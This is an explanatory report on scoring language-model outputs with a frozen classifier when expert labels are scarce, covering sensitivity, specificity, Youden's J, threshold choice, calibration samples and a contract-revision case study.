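# Using a frozen classifier to score generated text when expert labels are scarce

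## Scoring generated text with a fixed classifier

A language model can write far more text than any expert has time to read. The right people to judge whether the text is good enough to use are experts, such as lawyers for contract clauses or doctors for clinical notes, but their time is expensive. Developers therefore often use a classifier to label each text acceptable or unacceptable, and report the share it accepts as the success rate of the system that wrote the texts.

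Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU, count the words that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. This works poorly when there are many good ways to write the same thing. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021) note in *On the Use of Linguistic Features* that many valid chatbot replies share no words with the reference. A large part of a classifier's appeal is that it can score an output without a reference text.

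The developer runs the system under evaluation, the generator, on a set of inputs and keeps every output. The classifier gives each output a score, usually the probability that the text is acceptable. The developer uses a threshold, often 0.5, to turn each score into a verdict, then reports the share of outputs accepted. If the classifier accepts 108 of 200 rewritten clauses, the reported figure is 54%. Some developers train a classifier for the purpose, while others instruct a large language model to give the verdict directly. Both are judges, meaning automatic classifiers whose verdicts stand in for an expert's.

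### Why the classifier stays fixed

A frozen classifier keeps the same parameters, prompt and threshold while it scores outputs. Freezing makes scores comparable because, when the same classifier scores two generators, a difference between their scores cannot come from a change in the classifier. It also lets another person repeat the run and get the same score.

Perspective API shows what happens when the classifier isn't frozen. This free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, was for years the standard tool for scoring the toxicity of short texts. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without version numbers or a log of changes. In February 2023, for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) used the service to rescore the same prompts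 in an old dataset, RealToxicityPrompts. About 22,000 of them had scored above 0.5 for toxicity when the dataset was released. After rescoring, around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which Hartmann and colleagues put at a net fall of 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used toxicity benchmark. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an old published one would have mistaken a change in the classifier for an improvement in the language model.

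A hosted scorer can also be shut down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API stops working after 31 December 2026, and from then on nobody can rerun the evaluations that used it. A developer who keeps a copy of the classifier's weights avoids both problems.

A frozen classifier can still be wrong, however, and it will repeat the same mistake whenever it scores the same text. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) compares methods for generating reviews with requested attributes, and one of its main metrics is the accuracy of a fixed "official classifier". That classifier has a known tendency to return a default label when the text is badly degraded, so the study adds a language-model judge as a second check. For one of the methods, none of the 20 sampled outputs was a fluent review. Nine were repetition loops or jumbled words, and the other eleven were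 grammatical fragments about something else, such as city news. The official classifier will still assign a label to such text.

### True success rate, reported fraction and the classifier's errors

The developer wants to know the true success rate, θ, which is the fraction of outputs that experts would accept. The procedure yields the reported fraction, p, which is the fraction that the classifier accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it is common to report p alone, usually without any statement of uncertainty, and that p generally differs from θ.

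The difference depends on two rates. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly acceptable outputs that the classifier accepts, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly unacceptable outputs that it rejects. To estimate them, a developer needs a calibration sample, which is a set of outputs that both the experts and the classifier have judged. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 200 outputs.

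| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Experts reject | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

Here θ is 80/200, or 40%, while p is 108/200, or 54%. Sensitivity is 72/80 = 0.9 and specificity is 84/120 = 0.7. The classifier rejects 8 good outputs and accepts 36 bad ones, so p, the reported fraction, is 14 points too high. Accuracy, which is distinct from both θ and p, is the classifier's share of correct verdicts, 156/200 or 78%.

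In general the accepted outputs consist of the good ones that the classifier recognises and the bad ones that it lets through:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp)

The factor in front of θ is Youden's J, defined as Se + Sp − 1. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that accepts good and bad text at the same rate, and in the table it is 0.6. J measures how much the reported fraction changes with real quality. When J is 0, the reported fraction equals 1 − Sp regardless of the generator's output. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything, which has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 and therefore reports 100% for any generator.

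The classifier's errors can make p either higher or lower than θ. With the same sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues show that p is too high whenever θ is below 75% and too low whenever θ is above it. A poor generator produces many bad outputs that the classifier can accept by mistake. As the generator improves, such mistakes become rarer, and eventually the classifier wrongly rejects more good outputs than it wrongly accepts bad ones. At a θ of 90%, for example, p is only 84%. A developer therefore needs some idea of Se, Sp and θ to know the direction of the error.

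A stricter threshold rejects more bad outputs but also more good ones, so specificity rises or stays level while sensitivity falls or stays level. A reported fraction is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold used. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports state whether a score is raw or corrected for judge error, and give the estimated sensitivity, specificity and J alongside it.

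All of this assumes, as Lee and colleagues do, that human judges agree or that a rule fixed beforehand settles their disagreements. If two lawyers would disagree about a clause, θ has no definite value until someone decides whose judgment counts.

### Acceptable English and acceptable content

The word "acceptable" has two meanings in this field, and a classifier that is good at one can be useless for the other.

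Linguists call a sentence acceptable if native speakers find it well formed. The best-known collection of acceptability judgements is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. CoLA contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, most with the original author's verdict. For example, "They can sing" is labelled acceptable and "Maryann should leaving" unacceptable. The corpus covers violations of word form, sentence structure and some aspects of meaning, but excludes sentences that are odd only given knowledge about the world, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour".

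People disagree even on this narrow question. Warstadt and his co-authors asked five doctoral students in linguistics to judge 200 of the sentences, and the students' majority verdict contradicted the published label on 13% of them. They attribute about two of those percentage points to scanning errors and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect. The corpus also shows why accuracy is a weak measure of a classifier. About 70.5% of its sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that accepted every sentence would have roughly that accuracy but a J of 0. The best model in the 2018 study reached 77.2% accuracy on sentences from familiar sources.

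Researchers soon used CoLA classifiers as one component among several in metrics for generated text. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz scored chatbot replies using several features, including the pretrained 2018 classifier and a count of grammar errors. They kept these two features separate because a grammatical sentence can still seem wrong to a reader. For example, "the old man the boat" is grammatical if "man" is the verb. Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues (2022), in *RoMe*, trained their own classifier on CoLA, which was 80.6% accurate on sentences from sources not in its training data. They fed its score into a small neural network together with two measures of similarity to a reference text.

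The corpus is still in use, now more often to filter text. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of 750 museum objects from each of 15 vision-language models, 11,250 texts in all. To discard the badly written ones, they scored every sentence with a fixed revision of a CoLA classifier. A description passed if its sentences averaged at least 0.80, at least 80% of them scored 0.50 or more, and automatic checks found no damage such as cut-off endings. A prompted model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked the remaining 8,275 texts for coherence and completeness. Final pass rates ranged from 5.33% for DeepSeek-VL2 to 95.73% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, and only the five models above 90% were used in the main experiment.

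These rates are reported fractions, as defined above. GPT-5.4 passed on 73.73% of its texts, well below the rate for the much smaller LLaVA model. Its English may be worse, or it may write longer sentences and use a style that the screen penalises. A text goes to review if it contains a sentence too long for the classifier to process whole. Only human readers could determine which explanation is right, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the screening lacks independent human validation. They also exclude factual and cultural correctness from the screen, so a fluent description that names the wrong dynasty passes.

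Well-written text can still be unacceptable to a domain expert. A buyer's lawyer will strike out a clause that makes the buyer liable for the supplier's negligence, even if its English is flawless. A classifier that scores acceptability therefore has to learn what the experts in one field, and often in one organisation, will agree to.

Developers score other properties in the same way. For style, *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) grades imitations with a classifier that identifies the author of 53.2% of genuine abstracts correctly, against 0.5% by chance, and treats that accuracy as the upper limit for any imitation. For toxicity, Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose the cut-off for Perspective's score ad hoc and left it unreported. For factual consistency, *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual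 and Speech Generations* (2025) describes Q², which compares answers drawn from a source with answers drawn from a chatbot's reply. Q² makes the comparison with a natural-language-inference model, which tests whether one statement follows from another. The style-transfer study also prompts GPT-OSS-20B to judge whether an abstract describes the intended paper, and the model made 18 errors on 2,464 test pairs.

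### A contract-revision system scored by its own classifier

*Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu et al., 2025) provides an unusually clear example of expert acceptability when labels are scarce. The team came from New York University and the New York utility Consolidated Edison. When the utility negotiates a contract, the other side proposes changes to its clauses, some harmless and others carrying legal or operational risk. The system is meant to find the problematic changes and rewrite them so that the parties could accept them.

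Expert labels were very scarce, and the company supplied only 24 curated examples, six acceptable and six unacceptable revisions for each of two contract provisions. The team drew further examples from 20 contracts that the company had already negotiated, ten for services and ten for equipment, with the edits still visible. The team labelled a provision unacceptable if somebody had edited it during the negotiation, and acceptable if it differed from the company's template but nobody had edited it. Such labels are called weak because they come from a rule of thumb, not from an expert's judgment of the text. The data came to 430 labelled revisions, 287 acceptable and 143 unacceptable.

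The system works through a contract clause by clause. An acceptability classifier trained on synthetic revisions flags clauses that are likely to be rejected. A retrieval component looks up similar revisions from past contracts and related clauses from the current one. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, receives this material in its prompt and writes a new clause. The prompt also includes one or more worked examples, each showing an unacceptable revision and its corrected form. To evaluate the rewrites, the team reported the fraction that the frozen classifier accepted.

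With the off-the-shelf generator, the classifier accepted 59.1% of rewrites when the prompt held one demonstration and 67.5% when it held five. After further training that used the same classifier's score as the reward, which the paper calls acceptability-based alignment, the generator's acceptance rates were 80.8% with one demonstration and 81.9% with five. The results table doesn't include confidence intervals or the number of rewrites behind each percentage.

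In the notation above, each of the four numbers is a p. The corresponding θ is the fraction of rewrites that the company's lawyers would accept, which cannot be determined from the classifier's verdicts alone. The authors acknowledge that the metric depends on a classifier "that is not perfect" and defend it as "a practical proxy when labeled data are scarce". They also report two limitations that concern things a lawyer would check in a rewritten clause: the system struggles with fine changes of substance, such as a larger budget or a later milestone date, and it does not account for which vendor is on the other side, although a change that suits one vendor may not suit another.

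The abstract omits this caveat and claims "over 80% accuracy in both identifying and optimizing problematic revisions". "Accuracy" is the right word for identifying revisions, since the team compared the classifier's predictions with labels. But the figure for optimising them is the share of rewrites that the classifier accepted, and no expert labelled those rewrites, so their accuracy could not be measured. The abstract in the conference listing of *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* separates the two claims and calls the second "over 80% successful optimization". That is better, although a reader of the abstract alone would still not learn that success was measured by a classifier.

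## Building the classifier from few labels and freezing it

The acceptance rates in the contract study depend on the classifier that produced them. To build such a classifier, the developer has to write down what counts as acceptable, find labels, choose a model, set its threshold and record everything that must stay fixed, and each decision limits the next.

### Writing down what counts as acceptable

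Choosing the standard comes first because the same outputs can have quite different success rates under different standards. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), who built an early acceptability classifier in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, had GPT-3 explain why an answer to a common-sense question was right, or why one sentence did or did not follow from another. An explanation passed only if all three crowdworkers who judged it found it acceptable. Under that rule, 46.3% of GPT-3's first-choice explanations passed for the common-sense questions and 31.5% for the sentence pairs, and requiring only two approvals would have passed at least as many.

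The crowdworkers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.34 and 0.39 on the two tasks. When people disagree this much, the voting rule is part of the definition of θ, and the developer should settle it before labelling starts.

Breaking the standard into specific criteria can make it more explicit. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, graders mark whether a response meets each criterion in a list written by experts. Cohen's kappa, another agreement measure that corrects for chance, was 0.589 between two experts, 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.535 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the experts. So a prompted model can apply such criteria about as consistently as a second expert, although a kappa near 0.6 still means that graders disagree on many verdicts.

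The standard should also specify which reasons for rejection count. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, trained a classifier on 52,759 school test questions, 34% of which a testing programme had permanently rejected. The classifier caught 64% of the rejected questions overall. It caught only 16% of those rejected for problems such as corrupt data, which can't be detected from the text and arguably don't belong in the label. It also caught only 27% of those flagged for bias, fairness or accessibility. These problems do belong in the label, and the overall figure doesn't show that the classifier misses most of them.

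### Finding labels

People can judge a text faster than they can write one, so yes-or-no labels are a quick form of human supervision to collect. Wiegreffe and colleagues used them to train a filter that picked the best of five GPT-3 explanations. With about 5,000 single votes, the filter picked an acceptable explanation for 57.4% of the common-sense questions. Training on the combined votes of three people took three times the labelling and raised this only to 59.9%. Choosing by GPT-3's own probabilities gave 52.0%. A perfect filter would have reached 82.0%, because the remaining questions had no acceptable explanation among the five.

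Most organisations cannot get 5,000 verdicts from lawyers or doctors, but they can extract weak labels from past decisions, as Maeda and Lu did with rejected test questions and the contract team did with tracked edits. Such labels contain errors. The contract team's rule would mislabel a harmless clause that a negotiator edited to fix its wording, and a bad clause that the negotiator left unedited in exchange for a concession elsewhere.

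Another option is to have a large model supply the labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, had a Nemotron model label about a million answers as correct or incorrect, then trained a much smaller classifier on them. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations on a random sample and agreed with the synthetic labels 97.5% of the time. For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, 100,000 training examples worked as well as the full million. But the labelling model could compare each output with a reference answer. No such answer exists for whether a utility's lawyers will accept an indemnity clause, so agreement this high is unlikely there.

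Noisy labels are more tolerable in training than in testing because a classifier can average over many errors in its training labels, while an error in a test label directly affects the estimate of the classifier's accuracy. A developer with very few expert labels should therefore probably save them for testing and train on cheaper ones.

### Inside the contract classifier

Topollai and colleagues had too few real revisions to train on, so they used a language model to write more. Because the contracts were sensitive, they ran everything on their own machines, which limited the size of the model. They showed LLaMA 3.1 8B three examples, each a contract provision with one acceptable and one unacceptable revision, and asked it to write revisions of another provision.

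To choose the model and the number of demonstrations, they compared embeddings of real and synthetic text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The distance between two subsets of the real data was 0.08. The distance between the real and synthetic sets was 0.14 with three demonstrations and 0.31 with one. For a compressed 70-billion-parameter model with one demonstration, it was 0.46.

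The team then compared each synthetic revision with its 20 nearest real revisions and discarded it if most of those had a different label. About 27,000 synthetic revisions remained.

The classifier is simple. The team used an existing model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, to convert each revision into an embedding x, and the k-means algorithm to group the embeddings into clusters of similar clauses. Each cluster k has its own logistic regression, which gives the probability that a revision is acceptable:

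P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wₖ · x + bₖ)))

Training sets the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ. A new revision goes to the regression for its nearest cluster. Separate regressions let the classifier apply different criteria to, say, insurance and payment clauses.

The alternative was to prompt LLaMA for a verdict and a short justification. Topollai and colleagues call this "zero-shot", although the prompt included similar past revisions with their labels. The table gives the results on the 430 real revisions. Sensitivity, specificity, J and the whole last row are calculated from the published accuracy and F1, and do not appear in the paper. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of accepted revisions that are truly acceptable.

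| Judge | Accuracy, synthetic test set | Accuracy, real revisions | F1, real revisions | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted LLaMA | not reported | 65.7% | 0.682 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression, no clusters | 84.4% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression, 5 clusters | 85.6% | 82.8% | 0.878 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression, 8 clusters | 85.9% | 84.7% | 0.889 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
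| Accept everything | not applicable | 66.7% | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The trained classifiers are clearly more accurate than the prompted model, but they make different mistakes. The prompted model rejects nearly half of the good revisions and accepts only about 13% of the bad ones. The best trained classifier accepts most of the good revisions, but also about 30% of the bad ones.

The classifier trained only on synthetic text, but the 430 real revisions used to test it are not independent of that text, because real revisions served as demonstrations for the model that wrote it. Topollai and colleagues mention that the synthetic set contains many near-duplicates derived from roughly 400 unique examples, so most of the real revisions probably contributed. The filter then removed synthetic revisions whose labels conflicted with those of their real neighbours. The remaining synthetic revisions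 tend to be slightly reworded versions of the test revisions with the same labels, so a classifier that learns them will tend to label the test revisions correctly.

The effect of clustering is hard to interpret for the same reason. Going from no clusters to eight raised accuracy by 5.4 points on the real revisions but only 1.5 points on the synthetic test set. The clusters may capture real differences between provisions, as the team intended, but they may also let the classifier follow the leaked labels more closely.

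A cleaner test would have set aside several whole contracts from the 20 before anyone wrote a prompt or ran the filter. Splitting by contract matters because revisions from the same negotiation are likely to resemble each other. Maeda and Lu similarly kept all test questions about the same passage together when they split their data. Even with whole contracts held out, most of the test labels would come from the tracked-edit rule, so the result would measure agreement with that rule more than with lawyers.

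Two other features of the data could mislead the classifier. About 75% of the unacceptable revisions fall under a handful of provisions, such as indemnification, insurance and time of performance, so a classifier could do fairly well by recognising the type of clause without assessing the change. The model that wrote the synthetic revisions is also the generator whose output the classifier later scores. If that model makes the same mistake in both its "acceptable" and its "unacceptable" examples, those examples don't train the classifier to penalise the mistake.

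### Trained judges and prompted judges

Training did better than prompting in the contract comparison, but the prompted model had only 8 billion parameters. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that examples and other guidance in the prompt help most judges of 14 billion parameters or more, but not most smaller ones. A larger prompted model might have done considerably better on the contracts.

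Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) found in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* that a trained model needed about 100 labels on average to overtake a prompted one, but far more on yes-or-no tasks. On CoLA, a corpus of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences, a small fine-tuned model overtook the best prompted model at 350 labels, but needed 700 to stay ahead once the researchers allowed for random variation between training runs. On a yes-or-no reading test, the figures were 4,250 and 6,000. The prompted models included GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA 3 8B, and these numbers would probably be higher with current models.

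Small models still do very well when labels are plentiful. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared embedding models with prompted language models on eight classification tasks. The best embedding model averaged 90.8%, and the best prompted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85.2%. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which the contract team used, scored 89.3%. Running the full benchmark of 37 tasks cost $0.07 with Qwen3-Embedding-4B and $154 with Gemini. El Assadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The embedding classifiers could use the whole labelled training set, while the language models were given at most five examples, and some of the embedding models had been trained on similar data.

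Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter classifier that matched prompted judges up to 70 times its size at checking answers against a reference. However, a trained judge can fail badly outside its training task. In the same study, the largest version of JudgeLM, a family of models built for judging, correctly judged only 44.3% of answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 99.0% for a prompted 14-billion-parameter model.

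Prompted models of modest size can also judge well. In *SLMJury* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 matched 89.55% of the reference verdicts across eight benchmarks without training as a judge. *JudgePanel* (2026) proposes a middle course, which is to take a compact model already trained to judge and adapt it to a new field with 200 to 500 human labels.

The best reason for caution about training comes from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), which studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. One benchmark creates its test cases by inserting an error into a run. In one group of 311 runs, this process accidentally made the agent's written reasoning stop right after the error in almost every case. Small models fine-tuned on these runs found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, against 58.8% for GPT-4.1.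 Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error, which removed this clue but left the error in place. The fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 4.

The pattern was similar on a second benchmark, which mixes inserted errors with natural failures. A simple word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier scored 65.7% on the inserted errors and 20.0% on the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% and 54.5%.

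Synthetic contract revisions could contain similar clues, since a model told to write an unacceptable clause may do so in a recognisable way. An easy check is to train a second classifier on only part of the input. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one on the explanation without the question. It picked an acceptable explanation for 47.3% of the common-sense questions, against 59.9% for the full filter and 30.6% for random choice. Much of what the filter had learned was therefore present in the explanation alone. The equivalent for contracts would be a classifier trained only on the type of provision. If it came close to 84.7%, there would be little evidence that the full classifier could assess the revisions themselves.

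With a few hundred expert labels, neither approach is a safe default, so the developer should build one judge of each kind and compare them on expert-labelled outputs that were not used to build either.

### Why accuracy and F1 can pick the wrong judge

The contract table shows why accuracy and F1 are poor measures for that comparison. Both rank the prompted LLaMA model below a judge that accepts everything, even though such a judge would give every generator 100%. J ranks the two correctly, with 0 for the judge that accepts everything and 0.42 for the prompted model. The prompted model is only 0.07 behind the trained classifier without clusters on J, but 13.6 points behind on accuracy.

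Accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad outputs in the test set, as the CoLA example showed. F1 also depends on the mix, and it ignores correct verdicts on whichever class the developer labels "negative". Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures always rank judges the same way. Neither depends on how common good outputs are, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. J also determines how much of a true difference between two generators appears in their reported fractions.

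Collot and colleagues give a case from safety testing in which 83 of 1,000 responses broke the rules. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and a higher F1, but A has a higher J (0.61 against 0.49). A judge that never flagged anything would be 91.7% accurate, better than either. In their second case, with 200 violations in 1,000 responses, one judge caught 50 and wrongly flagged 20, while the other caught 40 and wrongly flagged none. The first judge has a slightly higher J, although the second is slightly more accurate.

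The researchers also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges with random error rates and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. They defined the best judge as the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly. They then recorded how often each measure picked that judge and the average loss in ranking accuracy from relying on the measure.

| Measure used to choose the judge | Best judge chosen | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
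|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 for each class) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The ranking of the measures is more informative than the exact percentages. The simulation draws each judge's error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges are worse than guessing, which is unlikely among judges that a developer would seriously consider. The paper's main text reports 200 outputs per model and 800 labelled examples, but its appendix reports 2,000 of each. Balanced accuracy still stayed ahead of the other measures when Collot and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples from 25 to 51,000.

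J does not account for random noise. A judge that flags few outputs has a less variable reported fraction, which can make up for a lower J. How well a judge can detect a small difference between two models depends on J divided by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of outputs that the judge flags. In Collot and colleagues' published counts, this ratio is 1.55 and 1.53 for the judges in the first case, practically a tie. In the second case it is 0.88 and 1.02, which favours the judge with the lower J. J is a good first criterion, but a small difference in J should not decide which judge to use.

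### Setting the threshold on separate labels

The usual threshold of 0.5 can be a very poor choice. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) tested language models that classify medical images. At 0.5, one model never identified a normal scan as normal, so its sensitivity was 0 and its specificity 1. At 0.005, the same model had a sensitivity of 0.945 and a specificity of 0.696, raising J from 0 to 0.64. The researchers chose the new threshold on a validation set by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Choosing a threshold in the same way might have improved the prompted contract judge, since its low sensitivity and high specificity suggest that it was too strict.

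When a classifier separates the classes clearly, the threshold hardly matters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that their judge's accuracy was stable across a wide range of thresholds.

The best threshold also depends on what the classifier is for. When Maeda and Lu lowered the threshold for flagging a test question from 0.5 to 0.25, their classifier caught 90% of the bad questions instead of 64%, but passed only 42% of the good ones instead of 81%, so J fell from 0.45 to 0.32. They suggest that the lower threshold could still be worthwhile when a machine writes the questions, because it is better to discard a good question than to have a person review a bad one. That reasoning applies to filtering, but a developer measuring a success rate would normally prefer the threshold with the higher J.

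Labels that helped to train the classifier or set its threshold cannot also measure its errors. Training fits the classifier partly to chance features of its training examples, so it does better on them than on new text. Choosing a threshold also makes results look better on the sample used to choose it, even if the classifier's scores are random. Suppose a classifier gives random scores to 20 good and 20 bad outputs, and the developer picks the threshold with the highest J on those 40. The true J is 0 at every threshold, but the highest J in the sample will average about 0.17. With 200 of each, it will still average about 0.06.

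The same applies to a prompt, which a developer can revise until it fits the labelled examples. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) sets a good example of how to avoid this, using 540 labelled outputs to tune the judge's prompt and another 108 to test it. The researchers labelled the outputs without seeing the judge's initial scores or which model had written each one. Collot and colleagues likewise advise setting the threshold on labels kept apart from the test set.

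Using new annotators makes the test stricter still, because the filter may have learned the habits of the earlier ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked people who had done none of the earlier labelling to rejudge one of their test sets. The share of sentence pairs for which the filter picked an acceptable explanation fell only slightly, from 38.7% to 35.0%.

### Freezing and recording the classifier

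Once the threshold is set, the developer should save the whole system, not just the weights of its last stage. For the contract classifier, this means the exact version of the embedding model, the cluster centres, the eight sets of regression weights, the rule that assigns a revision to a cluster, and the threshold. If someone replaced the embedding model with a newer version, the old regression weights would no longer fit the new embeddings. The settings that Topollai and colleagues publish name the embedding model and the clustering algorithm but omit the threshold and the fitted cluster centres and weights.

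To freeze a prompted judge, the developer has to record its model version, full prompt and sampling settings. If the judge retrieves examples from a database, as the prompted contract judge did, the developer has to freeze the database too. Otherwise each newly stored contract could change the verdict on an old clause. If the model is hosted, its provider may also alter or withdraw it.

The developer must also measure error rates on the exact classifier that will score the outputs. Retraining the same design with a different random seed gives a somewhat different classifier. For this reason, Pecher and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times, and they found that results varied most when labels were few. Error rates averaged over several runs describe the training method rather than any single classifier, so the developer should choose one trained classifier, freeze it, and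 measure its errors. After any later change to the model, prompt or threshold, the developer needs to measure the errors again.

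## Measuring the classifier's error rates

After freezing the classifier, the developer has to estimate its sensitivity and specificity on the text it will score. The estimates depend heavily on which outputs the experts label and on how reliable their labels are.

### Drawing and labelling a calibration sample

The safest method is to have experts label a random sample of all the outputs of the generator under test. Each generator has its own typical mistakes, and a classifier may catch some kinds more often than others. Labels on another generator's outputs, or on text that people wrote, are therefore a weaker guide to the classifier's error rates. The contract study has this weakness because its published accuracy is for revisions from real negotiations, but the classifier was then used to score clauses that LLaMA wrote.

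Experts should label the outputs without seeing the classifier's verdicts or scores. People tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The developer should also shuffle the outputs, because a batch of only rejected ones reveals the verdict.

The estimates are then simple proportions, as in the earlier table of 200 invented outputs.

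### The contract classifier's errors, reconstructed

The contract classifier's sensitivity and specificity, given earlier, are calculated from four counts. The counts can be derived from the accuracy and F1 that Topollai and colleagues published, because the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable revisions are known. The two rates, the counts and the intervals below are calculations and do not appear in the paper.

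Let a be the number of true accepts, b false rejects, c false accepts and d true rejects. The published figures give four equations:

a + b = 287

c + d = 143

(a + d) / 430 = 0.847

2a / (2a + b + c) = 0.889

An accuracy of 84.7% on 430 revisions means 364 correct verdicts and 66 errors, so b + c = 66. Putting this into the formula for F1 gives

a = (0.889 × 66) / (2 × 0.111) ≈ 264

The other counts follow by subtraction.

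| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled acceptable | 264 | 23 | 287 |
| Labelled unacceptable | 43 | 100 | 143 |

The classifier's sensitivity is 264/287, or 0.92, and its specificity is 100/143, or 0.70, so Youden's J is 0.62. Because the published F1 is rounded, the number of true positives could also be 263 or 265, but that changes each rate by less than 0.01.

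Each rate needs an interval. For x correct verdicts out of n, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

The intervals are 0.88 to 0.95 for sensitivity and 0.62 to 0.77 for specificity. The specificity interval is wider because there are half as many unacceptable revisions as acceptable ones, and because a proportion near 0.5 varies more from sample to sample than one near 1. The approximate interval for J is 0.54 to 0.70.

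Small samples give imprecise estimates. The company's curated examples included only 12 acceptable revisions. If a classifier got 11 of them right, its estimated sensitivity would also be 0.92, but the interval would run from 0.65 to 0.99. The more familiar formula of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors would give 0.76 to 1.07, and a proportion can't exceed 1.

These intervals treat the revisions as independent, although nearly all of them came from 20 contracts. For grouped data, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the group size and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Each contract contains about seven unacceptable revisions, so if the classifier's errors within a contract had a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, the specificity interval would be about a quarter wider. Spreading the calibration sample over many contracts reduces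 this problem.

### Why labelling only rejected or uncertain outputs misleads

Expert labels give the wrong error rates if they are spent on the outputs that the classifier rejected or was unsure about, though they can still help to improve the classifier. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test result affects who gets the definitive examination.

In the invented example of 200 outputs from the start of the report, the classifier accepted 72 good and 36 bad outputs and rejected 8 good and 84 bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. If the experts label only the 92 rejected outputs, the estimated sensitivity is 0 and the estimated specificity is 1, because the sample contains no accepted outputs.

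Suppose the experts also label a random quarter of the accepted outputs and find the expected 18 good and 9 bad. Pooling all the labels gives a sensitivity of 18/26, or 0.69, which is about 0.2 too low, and a specificity of 84/93, or 0.90, which is about 0.2 too high. These errors nearly cancel in J, which comes out at 0.60, almost exactly right. A plausible J therefore does not mean that the two rates are accurate.

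Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects the estimates. Each accepted output had a one-in-four chance of being labelled, so each labelled one counts four times, which restores the 72 good and 36 bad outputs. The rejected outputs were all labelled, so each counts once. Sensitivity is then 72/80 = 0.9 and specificity is 84/120 = 0.7.

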